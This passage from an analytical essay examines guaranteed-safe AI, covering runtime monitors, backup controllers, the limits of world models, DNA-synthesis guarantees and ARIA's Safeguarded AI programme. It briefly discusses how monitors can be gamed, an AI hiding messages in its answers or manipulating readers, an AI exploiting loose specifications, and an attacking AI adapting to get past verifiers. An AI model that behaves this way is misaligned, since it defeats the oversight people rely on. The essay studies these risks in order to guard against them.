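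Learned robot controllers are a harder test for monitors. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor, set to give false alarms in 5 percent of runs on validation data, gave them in 26.5 percent of test runs. Another gave them in only 2.3 percent, but intervening on its alarms still had a positive estimated cost. Many runs soon became impossible to rescue, and in one set of tests the first monitor's alarms were no better timed than random ones. All 262 failures were runs that timed out, so a monitor could score well simply by raising the alarm in long runs.

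*Dual Stress* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a simulated vehicle. Braking fully from the moment of the alarm prevented the collision in 82 of 85 replayed scenarios that had originally ended in one. The paper had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm, which might also have prevented many of the collisions. Still, the result shows that a warning can come early enough to be useful when braking is an option.

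*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) points out that monitors depend on assumptions too. For example, a monitor based on conformal prediction loses its guarantee if operating conditions stop resembling the calibration data. A change in conditions can therefore invalidate the model and the monitor's error rate at once.

### What takes over after an alarm

Simply switching the system off may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller is unsafe to disable while the car is moving. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The car's backup would meet fewer safety requirements under weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and there could be several levels of backup.

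The weaker assumptions are essential. In ModelPlex, the backup action comes from the verified model, and an alarm means that this model has just failed. The backup's proof therefore applies only if the system's departure from the model stays within the bound δ. In the tank example, the backup can drain 1 litre per second. That can offset an unplanned inflow of 0.05 litres per second, but if the inflow exceeds 1 litre per second, the level keeps rising even with the backup draining at its maximum rate.

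The same cause can also make both controllers fail. Suppose a monitor detects ice when the wheels slip, and the backup responds by braking. If the backup's safety proof assumes a dry road, the car will need about 220 metres to stop instead of 43. For the backup to work on ice, the car must already be moving slowly enough when the backup takes over, which brings back much of the drawback of conservative modelling.

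Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limiting how long each proof must hold. A developer could deploy the system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Short periods are easier to verify because errors have less time to grow. The runaway cart's error was 0.125 metres after two steps but reached 1.04 metres after six, so an accurate position reading every two steps would have kept it small.

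*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies a similar idea to a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft. Its monitor verifies only the region the satellite could soon enter, and repeats the check as the satellite moves. This avoids verifying the whole state space in advance, but each check still relies on a model of how the satellite moves.

Renewing a proof does not remove the risk of an error that the monitor can't detect, and that risk adds up from one period to the next. The short horizon helps only if each renewal check uses new information about the world.

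Monitoring has two roles in Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In the work on tools, it is the last of six capabilities for collaboration between people and AI, an extra layer of defence that brings anomalies to people's attention. In the work on applications, teams may combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup into one system, and would then certify their combined behaviour. The second role is more demanding because the proof has to show that the backup can recover from any state in which it might take over.

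### Harm that appears too late

Braking suits this approach unusually well. A car's sensors detect a dangerous movement within a fraction of a second, the car can stop within seconds, and a stationary car is usually safe. Even the racing car's missing laser rays might have set off an alarm in time to brake, though Ivanov and colleagues did not test this.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other applications, including medical advice and the design of geoengineering to stabilise the climate. Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 new patients a day to take a drug that damages the liver after six months. By the time the first cases appear, about 180,000 people have received the advice. The backup can stop the advice, but it can't restore the model's safe state, in which nobody has taken the drug.

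ModelPlex's tests show why this is hard to fix. The controller and prediction monitors check a command before it takes effect, but they use the model to do so. Only the model monitor compares the model with what happened, so it can run only after the action. If the model wrongly represents the drug as harmless, the advice passes both advance checks, and evidence of the error arrives six months later.

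Looking for early signs can shorten the delay. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) notes that a monitor can only detect violations that appear within a finite stretch of a run. Its method therefore also monitors a certificate, a function whose behaviour at each step is supposed to guarantee safety. A failure of the certificate can give warning before the harm occurs. For the drug, regular blood tests could similarly reveal liver damage before patients fall ill. But someone has to know which early sign to measure, and a model that leaves out the liver gives no reason to test it.

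A developer can also limit how much the system does before the evidence arrives, for example by letting it advise 100 patients and waiting six months before allowing more. Waiting gives up much of the speed that makes the system attractive, and slower harms would need longer waits. The limit fails when a single action does all the damage. If an AI system releases an engineered organism that spreads on its own, a monitor may detect within days that the model was wrong, but no backup can recall the organism.

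## From engineered systems to general AI: which parts of the world can be modelled

Nobody can retrieve a released organism, so a guarantee against releasing one has to come from a model that is correct from the start. Critics and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI disagree about whether such models are possible, often using the example of a machine that makes DNA to order.

Some critics object that living things are too complex to model. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, they argue, a verifier would have to simulate the entire body at the molecular level, starting from detailed measurements of that body. Scientists are far from being able to take such measurements or run such a simulation. One leading simulation in 2022 covered about 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes.

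Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Adding a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper and now directs ARIA's programme, answered both objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely work or that it would remove all risk from AI. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large AI models are too complicated to reason about. The proofs would instead concern what the AI system produces, such as a plan or a small controller.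 That leaves the question of which parts of the world people can model well enough to check a plan against.

### Written assumptions and missing ones

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either.

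The second claim is too strong. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate how they work. The evidence that they are safe comes from trials and long experience. That evidence still rests on the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones, so the first claim holds. And for harms too rare or too terrible to learn about from experience, a model may be the only option.

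Explicit assumptions, such as the braking limits for self-driving cars, are easier to dispute and monitor. But they may still be false, and builders can write down only the assumptions they notice. The racing car's LiDAR model included a formula for the distance to a wall but left out reflections, so its builders had implicitly assumed that every laser ray returns to the sensor. Because this assumption was not written down, a reviewer could have checked every line of the model without finding a mistake.

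Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats also leaves out whatever nobody thought of. But with a formal model, a verifier can check every combination of the things the model includes, which people working from a list cannot do. This advantage is greatest when people can read the model. If the model is a trained neural network, its assumptions are encoded in its weights and are hardly more explicit than those of the AI system being checked.

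### An attacker needs less knowledge than a verifier

An attacker needs to know much less about the world than someone proving safety does, because the attacker needs only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover every plan the verifier would approve. Dalrymple and colleagues overlook this difference when they argue that dangerous AI implies a predictable world.

Suppose only 30 percent of the attacks an AI system expects to work actually do. If it makes ten attempts that succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A verifier that wrongly approved 1 percent of harmful plans would be far more accurate than this attacker but still not accurate enough. The attacker can also watch what happens and adjust, so it doesn't have to predict far ahead.

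Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws a similar distinction between prediction and assurance. A predictive model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To show that a car is safe, engineers need to know how worsening visibility changes the risk, and they may not be able to learn this from past data. For example, people tend to slow down in fog, so accident records from foggy days would understate the danger to a car that keeps its speed. Zou notes that current world models are not usually designed to represent causes, limits on uncertainty or the conditions under which they apply.

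One of Ammann's own examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot can still win a match if it misjudges an occasional shot, but a safety proof has to cover every shot.

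Even if a capable AI system understands the world well, people can't use that understanding in a proof until someone turns it into a model they can check. Ammann wants AI assistants to help experts write such models but opposes fully automating the work, because an AI system's mistakes or deliberate deception could then end up in the model.

A developer can make the verifier's task easier by limiting what the AI system may do. If the verifier rejects every plan that goes beyond well-understood conditions, the world model only has to be right within those conditions, but the system can't act outside them.

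### Known laws and unknown starting points

Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate guaranteed-safe AI, say there is good reason to think that current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains. The effects of quantum gravity, for example, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. A proof based on those theories would deserve great confidence if the specification also kept the system within the domains where the theories are known to hold.

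We can know the right equations and still be unable to solve them. Describing the joint quantum state of n particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. To keep the proof sound, someone would have to bound the error introduced at every layer. Engineers often skip the lower layers and measure the strength of a steel beam directly. This works well, but the proof then depends on the measurements as well as on fundamental physics.

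Even a model with perfect equations needs information about the system's starting state. Ammann replies that this information must be complete only for exact predictions. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and that may be enough for a safety proof.

This is a good answer for systems in which small differences fade, such as the repaired cart, whose controller halves any deviation at each step, but a poor one where small differences grow. If each person with a new disease infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round of infection alone. We can therefore conclude very little about next year from a model's correct bound of at most one infected person today. A spilled chemical, by contrast, usually becomes more dilute as it spreads. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind, writing that guaranteed-safe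 AI is best suited to areas that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's theorems on the limits of mathematics and computing are a less serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI than they may sound. Several recent papers argue that verifying general AI runs into the same limits, so better science would not be enough.

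In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

In a simplified version of the proof, system A judges whether programs eventually stop, and A itself always finishes. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "stops", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. Both "stops" and "doesn't stop" would therefore be wrong, so if A is accurate, it has to output "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, so a human can solve a problem that A can't.

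This limitation is acceptable in a safety verifier. The verifier would return "don't know" for G and block it, which would rule out only one contrived program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest that problems that require a system to reason about itself may become more realistic as AI becomes more general.

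*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of what programs compute, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, proving that no algorithm can always tell from a safe version whether the next version will be safe. The paper concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for narrow systems that have stopped changing.

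These results rule out a verifier that works for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs. For instance, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print 0 will print 0. Developers can design systems to be easy to verify and discard any for which the verifier finds no proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, although the computation might take impractically long. Developers could also pause a system after every change until the verifier has checked it again. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice of availability, which may be large but is not impossible.

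A verifier that reads the program can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as when the absolute-value network's inputs were split into two cases. The paper also argues that a verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many inputs, so the system could always misbehave on one the verifier missed. This is true of testers who see only a system's outputs, but not of all verifiers.

Both papers' theorems assume that safety already has a precise mathematical definition, and show limits on what a solver can do with it. They don't address whether a world model is accurate. Even with a solver that had none of these limits, the racing car would still have crashed when the laser rays went missing.

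### One DNA machine, four specifications

Harm is hard to define mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed. They consider forbidding a chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, which would avoid modelling everything the advice might lead to. But then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

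Learning the specification from human behaviour is also a problem, because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences equally well, no matter how much is collected. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and a system that plans a building for that person has to distinguish between the two.

A specification for a single machine can avoid many of these difficulties. The table shows how much of the world a verifier would have to model for four guarantees about a DNA synthesiser. Each row includes the requirements of the rows above it.

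| Promise | What the world model has to include |
|---|---|
| It never makes a listed DNA sequence | The list and the workings of the machine |
| It never makes DNA for a listed protein | The genetic code |
| It never makes a virus that can enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with human cells |
| It never makes anything harmful | The rest of the body, other species, evolution and what customers do |

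Keeping the first promise mostly requires comparing text. DNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine's software can compare every requested sequence with the list before the machine starts. Nobody could test all of the about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of just 200 letters, but a proof about the comparison program can cover every request because the program handles them all by the same rules. The proof still assumes that the machine makes the DNA specified by the software and that nobody has tampered with the machine. Engineers can inspect and test it for both.

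The second promise is only a little harder. Many DNA sequences produce the same protein, so a list of proteins covers variants that a list of DNA sequences would miss. The mapping from DNA to proteins is among the best-established facts in biology.

Proving the third promise would take much new science. Ammann proposes to check every protein that a virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, the verifier would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and check whether the viral protein could let the virus into the cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. This is much less work than simulating a body, but Ammann accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

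But checking one pair at a time isn't a sound over-approximation. To enter a cell, HIV normally has to bind to two proteins on the cell's surface, first CD4 and then another. A model that checked each pair separately might predict that neither protein lets the virus in. Ammann's fuller plan would catch HIV, because it flags any sequence whose product binds strongly to proteins on the cell surface. It would also flag many useful drugs, so Ammann suggests allowing a flagged sequence only if researchers have an antibody that neutralises its product. The guarantee would then be that doctors have a treatment ready, rather than that the product is harmless. Ammann says all this is beyond current capabilities.

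Hatfield-Dodds harshly criticizes proposals that a machine should prove its DNA safe for humans, saying this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the calculations would require quantum chemistry. This is a strong objection to the third and fourth promises, but it does not affect the first, which needs no microbiology once someone has written the list.

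The fourth promise also goes beyond biology. A crop disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. A virus that is harmless today could mutate. The same sequence might go into a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who ordered it, so the verifier would have to model the customer.

Dalrymple and colleagues make both the narrow claim, which defenders rightly call realistic, and the broad one, as critics say. They list synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. But one of their more ambitious examples is an AI system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit.

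A proof based on a list of known dangers gives no protection against a new pathogen that an AI system has designed. The proof remains correct, but it becomes less useful as AI gets better at biological design.

Hatfield-Dodds raises this problem more generally in a comment on Ammann's reply, saying that proponents talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. Ammann does accept narrow limits for each application, writing that the approach is not promising for chatbots because natural language is too open. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-author Ben Goldhaber likewise describes the goal as a quantified risk in a specific area, such as a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system breaks the safety limits for power infrastructure.

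Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could together leave a dangerous AI system with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, for example if proofs protected water supplies, power grids and DNA synthesisers. This strategy is reasonable, but it guarantees only the behaviour of the AI system's surroundings, not of the system itself. Its success also depends on how well people can guess which parts of those surroundings an AI system would attack.

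### People in large numbers

Systems such as power grids, which depend on millions of human decisions, lie between machines and individual people. Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI can handle human behaviour when it averages out.

Suppose each of a million households has a 1 percent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. On average, 10,000 kettles are on, with a standard deviation of about 100. We can calculate, without modelling any household's decisions, that the chance of more than 10,600 being on is roughly one in a billion.

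But if half the country is watching the same football match, many people may put the kettle on at half-time. If 5 percent of households do so in the same minute, 50,000 kettles are on, far above the limit of 10,600. British grid operators know about this effect and can plan for it. An AI system that sets electricity prices, however, could create new coincidences. For instance, a discount at six o'clock could make 100,000 electric cars start charging together. The model must then predict how people respond to the AI system's actions, and records from before the system set prices may be of little use for that.

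Where people are too hard to model, a developer can limit the information that reaches them. A capable AI system might hide messages in its answers or choose answers that manipulate the reader. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or give none, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If there were 1,024 correct answers, choosing among them could convey ten bits.

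This reduces the need for a model of human psychology, but few useful tasks have only one correct answer. Developers can sometimes make the answer unique by adding a rule, such as asking for the cheapest delivery route and, in case of a tie, the alphabetically first one. It is harder to see what rule would single out one correct piece of medical advice or one best bridge design. Ammann proposes a compromise that allows several answers but limits how much information the choice between them can carry.

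### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to test guaranteed-safe AI on physical systems. Dalrymple's original 2024 thesis for the programme proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within proven limits. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the task and a safety specification, then search for proofs that a separate program could check. Developers would also train the controllers to be easy to verify.

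Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials. The larger aim was to change how governments and companies saw their choices. Dalrymple argued that it could be rational for rivals to agree to use advanced AI only in this way if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn.

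The programme has changed a great deal since then. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning, but ARIA stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon anyway.

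ARIA later also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. The original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than giving people general chat access. According to the website of Ammann's programme, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains the change by saying that AI has progressed faster than expected and that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple adds that feedback comes faster in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

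None of these reasons is that the world models turned out to be wrong, so the change is not evidence that physical systems are too hard to model. But the cancelled round would have applied AI systems with safety guarantees to real physical problems, and it might have shown how much model error matters in practice. Some earlier projects are continuing, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work.

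Ammann's thesis lists climate, epidemics and the economy among the subjects for formal modelling, but says that verification there may have to aim for consistency, a lower standard than correctness. A proof of consistency can show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict one another, but not that the disease will spread as the model predicts.

### What verified software can guarantee

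Software has good examples of narrow guarantees that work, because people have already tried to break some of them. The best known is seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used verified components such as seL4 in real vehicles. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board.

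This is a much better record than that of the verified racing cars, all of which hit a wall. The main difference is that the security proofs are about things that have exact definitions because engineers designed them. A typical proof shows that one program can't read another's memory, and engineers designed both the programs and the rules for accessing memory. The racing car's proof was about a hallway, which no engineer had designed to match the model. For AI systems that translate code from one programming language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model needs to contain only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can and can't do.

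Even so, the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes data in a neighbouring row. A proof that the program never writes to that row can be correct, but it protects the data only if writing is the only way to change them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to build hardware from simple components, each with a proof based on physics and a way of revealing tampering. This would remove many such gaps, though the proofs would then depend on the manufacturer building the components as designed.

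Ammann writes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, but expects AI to change this. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

An AI system can still exploit a careless specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which is easy to add once someone notices it is missing. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, safety will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions that people have to check. The programme therefore spends part of its money on tools that help people find hidden assumptions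 and unexpected cases.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall, software that decides which messages may enter a network. Power grids and water systems used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A proof could show that the firewall admits only messages that carry a valid signature and follow the agreed format. Such a proof would be valuable and would require hardly any model of the outside world. But if an attacker tricks an operator into sending a signed command to open a floodgate, the firewall will correctly let it through. The verifier would need a model of the river, the town downstream and the operator to prove that the firewall never admits a harmful command.
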